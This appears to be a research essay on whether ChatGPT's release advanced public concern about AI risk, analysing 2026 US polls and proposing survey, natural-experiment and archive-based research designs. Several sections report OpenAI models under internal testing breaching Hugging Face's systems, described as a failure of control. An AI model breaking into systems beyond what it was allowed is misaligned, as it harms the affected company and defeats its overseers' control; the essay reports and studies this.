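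This example is limited evidence because the six months ran from about January to July 2023, when AI was already getting wide public attention. An unknown company with the same findings might have struggled to get a meeting with officials in 2021. The account of the officials' reaction also comes from Amodei, who has an interest in their taking his company's research seriously. Finally, a private briefing covers only the dangers that a developer has thought to look for, and Amodei admitted that it was hard to find all of a system's bad behaviour without first giving it to many users.

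Briefings would also have left out voters. Blumenthal said the word he heard "again and again" in Connecticut and from people around the country was "scary", and that nothing focuses the attention of Congress like an election. A president can order federal agencies to test AI systems because of what he saw in a meeting, but senators who want to pass a law that large companies oppose need the support of many colleagues, most of whom would never have been at the demonstration.

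## The rise in concern in 2026 as a test

Before 2026, the best example of an alarm raised without a new product was Blake Lemoine's warning about LaMDA, which faded within months. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal testing breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools for developers. By September, most Americans were telling pollsters they saw some risk that AI would destroy humanity. If the incident caused that fear, events inside a laboratory can alarm the public without a chatbot launch. For the incident to be the cause, fear must have risen after July.

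### Five polls in September and October

*Politico* commissioned the London firm Public First to ask about the danger directly, and Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported the results. Four other national polls followed within a month, reported in these articles: CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and the Associated Press's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), which describes a survey by the AP-NORC research centre.

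| Poll | When | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | 13–15 September, 2,064 adults | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% "almost certain", 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| CBS News | Published 18 September | AI models acting on their own to harm people | Most people worry about it |
| Economist/YouGov | 18–21 September | How serious AI's risks are | "Very serious" for 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents, 29% of Republicans |
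| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | Future AI systems potentially threatening human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |
| AP-NORC | Published 8 October | Pace of AI's development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

For the Economist/YouGov poll, The Economist/YouGov (2026) published tables covering 1,401 registered voters.

Some headlines overstated the poll results. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) covered the Politico poll, in which 37% called the risk significant or almost certain. There is a majority only if the 26% who called it moderate are included. Quinnipiac's 73% is higher partly because it is easy to agree that something "could potentially" be a threat. The same respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents doing harm on their own (33%).

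### How much had changed

The closest earlier match for Quinnipiac's question is Monmouth's from January 2023, when 55% were worried that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Quinnipiac's 73% is 18 points higher, less than four years later. But the two pollsters worded their questions differently, and the comparison can't show when concern rose.

YouGov has repeated, word for word, its question about AI ending the human race. The share who were concerned fell from 46% in April 2023 to 43% that November, in a smaller survey of 1,989 adults (YouGov, 2023). MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports that it had dropped to 36% by the end of 2024, in a survey of 1,110 adults. So part of any increase since then is a recovery to its level in the first spring after ChatGPT's release.

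Fear of extinction was already widespread before the Hugging Face incident. In October 2025, a YouGov survey of 1,770 adults for Yahoo News found that 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% thought it at least somewhat likely that people would lose control of it. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that, in the same survey, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a much lower level of fear. In its poll of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct. The share can't plausibly have halved in eight months, so most of the gap must come from the wording and from who was asked. These differences may also explain part of the jump from 27% in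 June to the Politico poll's 63% in September.

Broader measures of opinion hardly changed over the summer. In April 2025, 44% of respondents told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) put the figure at 55% in March 2026, and it was 53% in September. Nearly all of the increase since April 2025 came before the incident.

AP-NORC's 64% is not clearly a rise either. In February 2026, 63% already said AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). Another 16% chose Pew's "not sure" option, and excluding them would raise Pew's figure to 75%, well above AP-NORC's. In May, 71% told YouGov (2026) that AI was moving too fast.

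Judging by the surveys, fear for humanity's survival probably grew in 2026, at least among some groups. General dissatisfaction with AI had grown earlier and was roughly level by the autumn, so the surveys do not support the broader claim that concern about AI surged that year.

### What came before the September polls

Fear about jobs was one reason opinion of AI had soured earlier. In March 2026, Quinnipiac found that 70% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% a year before. TechSpot's *Pew survey* reports a slower rise on a similar question, from 64% in 2024 to 71% in June 2026. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly also fell after two years of slow improvement, from 31% in 2025 to 27% (Gallup, 2026).

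Data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on, turned people against AI companies faster than anything else pollsters measured. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed largely the same panel of Americans in February–March and again between 16 June and 19 July. Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%. The share who expected AI to affect the country negatively fell from 42% to 40%, a change that could easily be chance. People can evidently turn against local data centres without changing their minds about AI.

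That panel is a good "before" survey for the incident because it finished shortly before OpenAI announced the breach in late July. Pew Research Center (2026) also has a usable one, from 22–28 June. No "after" survey is as good. Quinnipiac's harm question covers the right period, but its waves are six months apart, and it asks about daily life, which the incident did not affect for most people.

By the time the Politico poll began on 13 September, people had heard warnings about AI as well as the news of the Hugging Face breach. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. A senior safety researcher at one of the big laboratories said publicly that there was more than a one in ten chance of AI killing everyone within ten years. Amodei then published an essay asking the leading American companies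 to cooperate on slowing down, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman endorsed it. No poll separates the effect of these warnings from that of the breach.

The warnings reached some people directly. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes how Molly Kinder, a mother walking home from dropping her children at school, stopped dead in the street when she saw insiders' posts about human extinction on social media. The content of the posts frightened her without her needing to try a new product. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* also followed a week of such warnings.

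The incident and the warnings were not independent, because a researcher who says that companies can't control their systems is much easier to believe a few weeks after one of those systems has broken into another company.

### Liberals and conservatives moved apart

Concern on YouGov's extinction question rose among liberals but not among conservatives. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. The liberals' 19-point rise is too large to be due to chance. Even if YouGov had asked only 300 liberals in 2026, sampling error would rarely exceed 6 points.

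Concern among conservatives may not have stayed flat throughout. National concern fell by 10 points between April 2023 and the end of 2024, and if conservatives' concern fell too, it must have risen again to return to 44%.

Chatbot use alone is a poor explanation for the split, because both groups had access to the same chatbots for the same three years. In the Annenberg panel, 33% of Democrats and 34% of Republicans had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, while 20% and 19% had not used it at all. If using chatbots generally raised or lowered people's fear of extinction, concern should have moved in the same direction in both groups. If the same experience frightened liberals but left conservatives unmoved, the split is explained by whatever made them interpret it differently.

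This argument has gaps. Party and ideology are different, and people who use AI equally often may use it for different purposes. Equal use in 2026 also doesn't prove that use grew equally after 2023.

Frequent users of AI have also not been consistently more or less worried about it than non-users. In April 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them (YouGov). But in the summer of 2026, when Annenberg asked a broader question, 29% of frequent users expected AI to affect the country badly, compared with 54% of non-users.

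Politics is a more likely cause of the split. President Trump dismissed the warnings about extinction and resisted a slowdown because he feared China would gain an advantage. This gave people who trust him a reason to discount the danger, and everyone else a reason to worry that nobody in charge was taking it seriously. AP-NORC found that 67% of Americans disapproved of how he was handling AI.

The parties had started to diverge before the incident, though. Republicans had been more concerned than Democrats since 2021, but by June 2025 the two were level, with 50% and 51% more concerned than excited. In a March 2026 YouGov poll, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned about the danger of any technology ending the human race.

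The partisan gap on the pace of AI may have widened over the summer. In May, 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans told YouGov that AI was moving too fast. A few weeks later, YouGov (2026) found 71% and 66% on a similar question. In October, AP-NORC found that about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans held that view. If that reflects a real change rather than a difference between pollsters, Republicans became less worried about speed in the months when alarm was greatest, which would fit the idea that they were following the president.

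Fear of extinction was common among voters of both parties. In the Politico poll, 70% of Kamala Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, and equal shares of the two groups thought this almost certain.

### People who called it marketing

Some observers thought the incident showed that OpenAI had been careless and others had been gullible. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, argues that OpenAI had not restricted its agents properly, and that journalists, researchers and politicians then spread "AI company ad copy" about how powerful the agents were. He cites an OpenAI engineering lead who called the incident a "watershed moment for computer security" at a security conference in Las Vegas. Others went further, including a policy analyst who saw evidence of "a whole emergent AI society". Higgins also notes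 that METR, the outside group that investigated, did not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards worked.

He is persuasive about the wilder descriptions, but his account is not very reassuring. If a company fails to restrict a system it is testing, and the system gets into another company's computers as a result, that is a failure of control, no matter who is to blame. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, who had little reason to advertise OpenAI's models, called the incident "very weird and unprecedented" (CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026)).

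Most of the public did not share the suspicion that the warnings were marketing. In the Politico poll, 26% thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction do it to make their products seem more powerful or important, while about half thought the leaders believed what they were saying. Yet Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People may find a warning more credible when it seems to go against the speaker's interests, or they may have already expected the worst of the industry and taken the warnings as confirmation.

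Even if Higgins is right about the hype, that has only a limited effect on the argument about ChatGPT. People reacted to what they were told had happened inside a laboratory, and a company can exaggerate a test as easily as a product launch.

### From fear to proposals

In Congress, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran responded to the incident with an AI Kill Switch Act. Amodei's call for a slowdown was also unusual because his own company would have to slow down.

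How much restraint the public wanted depended on the choices pollsters offered. In the Politico poll, 48% agreed that AI is now "good enough" and that development should pause, while 31% wanted it to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 47% chose a slowdown and 30% chose stopping until safety could be evaluated. CBS News also found that Americans would rather slow AI than stop it. Rules were more popular than slowing or stopping, with 86% in the Quinnipiac poll in favor of making companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

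Little of this demand was new. Before the incident, 68% of the Annenberg panel thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 65% in the spring. The incident gave politicians an occasion to act on what most voters already wanted.

It is less clear whether voters would act on it themselves. In Jain's poll, taken about eight weeks before the breach became public, 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but did not put it in their top two. By October, data centres had become a prominent issue in major midterm races, which suggests that the most effective political pressure on AI companies came from a local grievance. When New York's city council held a hearing on AI safety that month, a small group with placards gathered outside.

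### An alarm without a launch

The events of 2026 support, in one important respect, the view that attention would have come anyway. The models were being tested internally, and people became frightened in September after reading about a breach, a resignation and a set of warnings, rather than after trying a startling new product. Without public chatbots, attention to AI risk would have had to come from events like these, and in 2026 such events did raise concern.

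But the news reached people who had more than three years' experience of chatbots. They knew roughly what an AI model was, and many had used one that morning. Newspapers had reporters who covered AI full time, and Altman and Amodei were famous enough for their opinions to make headlines. Without chatbots, a reader in July 2026 might have passed over a short item about one unfamiliar software company getting into another's computers.

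Lemoine's case shows how an unprepared public might respond, but it differs from the breach in too many ways to show whether chatbots advanced or delayed public engagement with AI risk. In 2022 almost nobody had talked to a capable chatbot, and nearly every expert rejected Lemoine's claim. In 2026 the public had more experience with chatbots, and the breach was real. Either difference could explain why the alarm lasted longer in 2026.

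The reaction also depended on OpenAI telling people. It had reason to, because the victim was another company and regulators and journalists were watching closely. An unknown laboratory with no customers to reassure might have settled the matter privately.

The rise in concern counts against the strongest version of the habituation argument, that years of harmless contact leave people unable to worry. Most Americans had found chatbots useful and were still ready to believe that AI might kill them. A weaker version remains possible, because nobody knows whether people without that experience would have worried sooner or pressed harder for action.

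If public engagement had begun only with the Hugging Face breach, it would have started about three years and eight months after ChatGPT's launch, when AI could already break into another company's systems. Without ChatGPT, the breach might have happened later, since the money that chatbots attracted helped pay for stronger models. But people who first took notice then would have had to learn what a language model was while legislators were already deciding how to control one.

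## What evidence could tell the paths apart

The events of 2026 did not settle how much chatbots had prepared people to take the Hugging Face breach seriously. Researchers could get better evidence about ChatGPT's effect, partly from existing data, but it would help decide between the competing views only where they imply different results.

### What each view predicts

| Evidence | Release brought attention forward | Attention was coming anyway | Chatbots dulled concern | Prediction that two views share |
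|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern before and after release | Rises | Rises | Falls, perhaps after a brief rise | The first two expect a rise |
| Places with and without access | Rises more with access, or equally if news carries the effect | Rises about equally | Rises less with access | The first two can expect an equal rise |
| Users and non-users | Use worries people, or news worries both groups | Use makes little difference | Use makes people less worried | The first two can expect little difference |
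| Testimony of scientists and politicians | They credit products that anyone could use | They credit research, private demonstrations, or products with close substitutes | They say that using the products reassured them | The first two can expect people to credit ChatGPT |
| Attention relative to AI's abilities | Starts while AI is weaker than it would otherwise have been | Starts when AI is about as capable as it would otherwise have been | Falls further behind as AI improves | None |

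Evidence can't distinguish between views that all predicted it. The 14-point rise in concern that Pew measured counts against the simplest version of the dulling view, but people who think attention was coming anyway also expected a rise. Bengio's account of how ChatGPT unsettled him fits equally well with the possibility that, without ChatGPT, GPT-4 would have unsettled him a few months later.

The views differ completely on the last row, but we can't fill it in from observation alone. We would have to know how capable AI would have been when the public took notice if the release hadn't happened.

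We need to estimate separately how much the release changed opinion and how soon something else would have changed it as much. Surveys, news archives and evidence from countries where chatbots were blocked help with the first estimate, while company plans and old forecasts help with the second.

### Surveys already running at the launch

If pollsters happen to be interviewing people when a product comes out, researchers can compare the answers on either side of the date:

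1. Find a survey that asked the same questions before and after the launch.
2. Keep only the answers from a narrow window, such as two weeks on each side.
3. Check that the people in the two groups are alike in age, politics and education.
4. Estimate the jump at the launch, allowing for any trend already under way.

The narrow window makes the comparison persuasive, because little else changes in a fortnight. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies a version of this design to the 2024 US presidential election, comparing people's conversations with AI shortly before and after the Associated Press called the race. Hostility between political camps rose by 0.55 scale points. The researchers used the call instead of election day because everybody knew the election date in advance, and political attention had been building up to it.

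Anticipation is not a problem with ChatGPT, since even OpenAI's staff did not expect what happened. But news of ChatGPT spread slowly, whereas news of an election result reaches nearly everyone within hours. *People's awareness and acceptance of ChatGPT in Germany* (Kero, Akyürek and Flaßhoff, 2023) reports that about 28% of German internet users knew of ChatGPT in late January 2023 and about 46% in March. In a two-week window around the launch, most respondents on both sides would not have heard of it. A four-month window would also include the releases of Bing's chat mode and GPT-4.

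Germany has some of the best data for this design. *MeMo:KI*, a monthly survey of German opinion on AI by the research institute CAIS, was already running when ChatGPT came out. Its questions include whether people want AI in healthcare and what they think AI can do. The answers could show a change in broad attitudes to AI, but they would provide little evidence about views on extinction.

In the United States, a suitable survey stopped seven months before ChatGPT's release. Jones (2024) writes in *Support for AI Development* that he asked Americans every week from 2020 how much they supported or opposed developing AI. He posted his last update in April 2022. In April 2024 he started a daily survey with a similar question, arguing that only continuous measurement guarantees comparable data from before, during and after an important event.

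His weekly survey might have missed ChatGPT's effect anyway. In the last update, average support was 4.48 on a seven-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.12 to 4.83. With samples that small, the average has to move by about half a point between two weeks for researchers to distinguish the change from chance. In the later daily survey, average support took two years to fall by about that much. Combining several weeks of responses on each side of the launch would help, but it would also widen the window.

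Researchers can also use a computer to estimate when a trend changed, then look for an event that explains it. Jones estimated the date from his daily data and found that support rose until about 18 April 2025 and then fell. But the date is uncertain by more than a month in either direction, and so much happens in AI in two months that anyone looking for an event to explain the change will find one.

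Surveys that question different people each time have a further weakness when they compare users with non-users, because the makeup of each group can change between surveys. Among German ChatGPT users, concern about its effect on jobs fell from about 43% in January 2023 to 32% in March. Each survey included only about 100 users, so the drop could be chance. The March group also included people who had started using ChatGPT since January, and they may have been less worried to begin with. Rauchfleisch and colleagues found a similar problem in tweets, where new arrivals accounted for most of the change in tone. Surveys that follow the same people over time avoid this problem.

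### A before-and-after survey at Harvard

A March 2026 survey shows how much a before-and-after comparison can establish without a control group of similar people who do not experience the event. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote on the danger of superintelligent AI. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then drew out his arguments and raised objections for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

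About 180 people attended, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. People chose among seven ranges, and the median moved up by just one, from 50% to 70%.

Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised it and six lowered it. If rises and falls had been equally likely, 29 or more rises would occur about once in 17,000 tries. The same people answered both times, and outside events had little more than an hour to affect their answers, so something about the evening almost certainly raised their estimates. The Pew surveys can't support a similar claim about ChatGPT, because more than seven months of AI news separated them.

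But something other than Soares's arguments may have changed people's answers. People may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, or may have answered differently because they had already thought about the question once. A second audience, answering the same two surveys around a talk on something else, would have helped separate these explanations. Another 40 people completed only the first survey. If some of them left because they were unpersuaded, the results exaggerate the effect. Nobody checked whether the change lasted.

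People who had heard little about the subject changed their estimates the most. Nine of the 15 with "a little" prior familiarity raised their estimates and none lowered them, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. This suggests that argument can change newcomers' minds without a new product, although Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, when people may have judged their earlier knowledge differently. The audience was also unusual, with a median estimate of 50% before the talk, compared with 5% among AI researchers who were asked nearly the same question in a 2023 survey.

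### Places without ChatGPT

A control group for ChatGPT might come from a natural experiment, an event that nobody arranged for research but that exposes some people and not others. On 31 March 2023, Italy's government banned ChatGPT over data privacy, and OpenAI cut off Italian users for about four weeks. Researchers can use such a ban as follows:

1. Measure an outcome in Italy and in similar countries before the ban.
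2. Measure it again while the ban is in force.
3. Subtract the change in the other countries from the change in Italy.

The result is called a difference-in-differences. *Beyond Code* (2025) uses this method to compare software developers in Italy with those in France and Portugal. The comparison works only if Italian developers would otherwise have followed the same trend as the French and Portuguese, and the researchers acknowledge that the mix of developers may differ between the countries.

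The ban is a poor test of attitudes because many Italians got around it. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) estimates that the ban raised the share of searches about VPNs, which can hide a user's location, by 20.6 percentage points in the following working week. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) finds a sizeable but brief drop in output and attributes the recovery to users getting around the block. Both studies were about work and web use, so a study of attitudes would also need frequent opinion surveys from that spring.

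Even with such surveys, the ban would be hard to interpret. Italians had already had four months to try ChatGPT and read about it, and a government ban gives people a new reason to worry about a product. If surveys had found that Italians became more anxious in April 2023, that would not show that using ChatGPT had kept them calm, because the headlines about the ban might have frightened them.

Countries that OpenAI never served avoid this problem, but news still reaches them. ChatGPT influenced China, for example, even though access there was restricted. Some people found other ways in, and many could watch videos of what ChatGPT did. Tian, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Last Week with ChatGPT*, collected 145,219 posts about ChatGPT from Weibo, a Chinese social network, covering the five months after its release. Weibo users posted about ChatGPT some 16 times as often per month as other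 users later posted about Ernie Bot, a Chinese chatbot.

An example with invented figures shows why this matters.

| Invented country | Concerned before release | Concerned afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With access | 40% | 54% | 14 points |
| Without access | 40% | 49% | 9 points |

The difference-in-differences is 14 − 9 = 5 points. If the countries are otherwise comparable, that is the effect of access. But the 9-point rise may itself come partly from news about ChatGPT. If such news accounts for *n* of those 9 points in both countries, the release's total effect in the country with access is

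5 + *n*

which could be anything from 5 to 14 points, assuming the news didn't reassure people. If *n* is 7, the release raised concern by 12 points and the method missed more than half of that.

The method could even get the direction of the effect wrong. If concern had risen by 9 points in the country with access and 14 in the one without, the difference would be −5, which would suggest that ChatGPT had calmed people. Using it might have calmed them, but if news of it alarmed people in both countries by much more than 5 points, its release still raised concern overall. Judging whether release advanced public engagement therefore requires the total effect, while the difference is useful for finding out whether using a chatbot dulls concern.

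Data from a single country might separate the effect of news about ChatGPT from the effect of using it. Isaksen and colleagues asked Danes in 2024 whether they had used ChatGPT. Of the 4,704 who had not, 1,223 had never heard of it, but the researchers put all non-users in one group. Splitting that group would make it possible to compare people who had heard of ChatGPT with people who had not, and people who had used it with people who had only heard of it.

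Unfortunately, people who had not heard of ChatGPT after more than a year probably differ from everyone else. In the Netherlands, Dubèl and colleagues found that people who saw more coverage of ChatGPT learned of it sooner. Their statistical model predicts that 54% of people with fairly high exposure would learn of it between surveys, compared with 45% of people with fairly low exposure. People who had never heard of it may also have seen less news about AI in general.

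When a new product has a waiting list, the company could better isolate the effect of using it by admitting people in random order and surveying everyone on the list for several months. Enthusiasts couldn't choose to go first, and the test would last much longer than the British half-hour experiment. It couldn't measure the effect of news, which would reach everyone on the list.

### News and parliamentary records

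Archives let researchers look for a sudden change without having planned a survey in advance. In an interrupted time series, they count something every month, estimate the trend before the event, and compare what followed with a continuation of that trend. A simple version is

*Y* = *a* + *bt* + *cA* + *dA*(*t* − *T*)

where *Y* is the number of articles in month *t*, *T* is the month of the launch, and *A* is 0 before the launch and 1 afterwards. The earlier trend is *a* + *bt*. The sudden jump is *c*, and *d* is the change in how fast the number grows.

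German news coverage of AI provides an unusually flat baseline. bpb's *Veröffentlichte Artikel über Künstliche Intelligenz* (2024), a chart from the German government's civic education agency, gives CAIS's counts for 34 leading news outlets. They published an average of 108 articles a month on AI in 2020, 122 in 2021 and 113 in 2022. In January 2023 they published 365, and in May 674. They published 2,667 articles in the first five months of 2023, compared with about 570 expected at the 2020–2022 rate.

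AI improved a great deal between 2020 and 2022, but German coverage barely grew. This counts against the idea that technical progress would have gradually drawn the press's attention without a popular product. Another company's chatbot could still have drawn that attention a few months later, since the same kind of jump in coverage would then have appeared at a later date.

Coverage of AI can grow without becoming more worried. CAIS found that German reports mentioned AI's opportunities more often than its risks. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compared English-language articles about AI on 18 popular news sites from the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, and the share containing language about danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. The number of articles containing such language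 therefore rose from about 50 a month to 377, mostly because there was more AI news and only slightly because its tone changed.

Ryazanov and colleagues don't claim that ChatGPT caused the changes. They found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages, so their sample may understate coverage in the earlier months. They also had two people read a sample of sentences containing words about danger. Both found that sentences describing AI as a threat without naming a particular harm became about twice as common. News readers could take such a sentence as a warning about extinction or about exam cheating, so it is hard to say which danger the public was learning about.

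Opinion articles allow a sharper distinction. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, classified the risks discussed in 74 Swedish newspaper opinion pieces about AI. After ChatGPT's release, articles about concrete, immediate risks increased the most, while articles about hypothetical or existential risks increased only modestly. Politicians wrote 14 of the 74 pieces but none of the 11 on long-term risk. The sample is very small, though, and a single mathematician wrote four of those 11, so one more prolific writer could have made concern about extinction look considerably greater.

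Parliamentary records come closer to political action, but mentions of AI were already rising in some legislatures before ChatGPT. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), they were still rising in the US Congress and the British parliament in 2020, though they fell in Canada. Comparing only 2022 with 2023 would attribute to ChatGPT growth that was already under way.

*Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) reports that AI's share of substantive speech in 33 parliaments rose from 1.06% in 2023 to 1.70% in 2026. The share of that AI speech connected to work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%, so such speech accounts for about three-fifths of the growth. Because these figures start after the launch, they can't show what it changed. Many parliaments keep transcripts going back decades, so researchers could extend the analysis to earlier years and count mentions of extinction or loss of control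 separately.

### Company plans and old forecasts

News archives can't establish when a substitute for ChatGPT would have appeared, however clearly they show a jump in coverage at its launch. Launch calendars, board minutes, budgets and safety reviews from before 30 November 2022 would be better evidence than executives' memories. Researchers would need to collect each company's planned launch dates and any conditions attached to them, then check how often the company had kept to earlier plans. Documents written after ChatGPT's launch are much less useful because Google's "code red" changed its plans.

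The documents could also show how far the companies' decisions depended on one another. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that three companies each had a 40% chance of releasing a popular chatbot within six months. If their decisions were independent, the chance of at least one release would be 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. If all three depended on the same thing, such as whether the public would forgive a chatbot's mistakes, the chance could be as low as 40%. Interviews with one company at a time are unlikely to settle this.

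Most such documents remain private, and companies choose what to disclose. A lawsuit may make some public, but only those relevant to the dispute. Even a complete set would show only when a chatbot was due to launch, not how the public would respond. Meta's plans for BlenderBot, for example, could not have shown that the public would ignore it.

Forecasts archived before ChatGPT's release are free of hindsight. Researchers could look for forecasting questions about AI legislation or public concern, record the probabilities as they stood on 29 November 2022, the day before the release, and compare them with what happened. If forecasters already expected a wave of concern in 2023, that would support the view that attention was coming anyway.

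A low forecast would be harder to interpret. Forecasters might have expected no popular chatbot, expected one but misjudged people's reaction, or underestimated the technology. Kestin and Soares cite a 2021 Metaculus forecast of when AI would be able to win the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI reached that level more than a decade sooner than predicted. Ordinary forecasts also include the possibility of a release like ChatGPT, so they don't describe a world without one.

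A conditional question would come closer, such as "If no company releases a free chatbot before 2024, will Congress hold a hearing on extinction risk?" Few people would have thought to ask that in 2022. Forecasters could answer an equivalent question before the next major release, once assuming it goes ahead and once assuming it doesn't. They would still be guessing about the path not taken, but they couldn't adjust their guesses to fit the outcome.

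### Sputnik and facts that people already knew

Historians have long argued about a similar shock, the Soviet launch of Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Most Americans already had some idea that the Soviets had atomic and hydrogen bombs and had tested a long-range missile that August. The American admiral Rawson Bennett dismissed the satellite as "a hunk of iron almost anyone could launch". Much of the public was frightened anyway, because a country that could launch a satellite might be able to launch a nuclear warhead.

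The case for Sputnik's importance rests on how quickly policy changed. Less than a year after the launch, Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, which put large sums into American education. By 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget was three times its level before the launch. If the earlier facts had been enough to cause these changes, we would expect more of them to have happened before October 1957.

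The case against crediting Sputnik rests on what was already under way. Some members of Congress had been working on federal student aid before the launch, which helped them pass it. The United States was also preparing its own satellite, and launched Explorer 1 less than four months after Sputnik. The space age was therefore coming anyway, much as other companies' chatbots were.

But Explorer 1 would have alarmed Americans much less than Sputnik did, because an American satellite would not have been evidence that they were falling behind. A chatbot built on GPT-4 would have been a much better substitute for ChatGPT, since people could have learned from either one that a machine could write and converse. To judge whether a shock was replaceable, historians have to ask what people learned from it as well as how soon the same technology would have arrived.

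Researchers also have to look at what people did in response to their alarm. After Sputnik, Americans spent more on the race with the Soviet Union. A survey that recorded only how many of them were worried would not have shown that.
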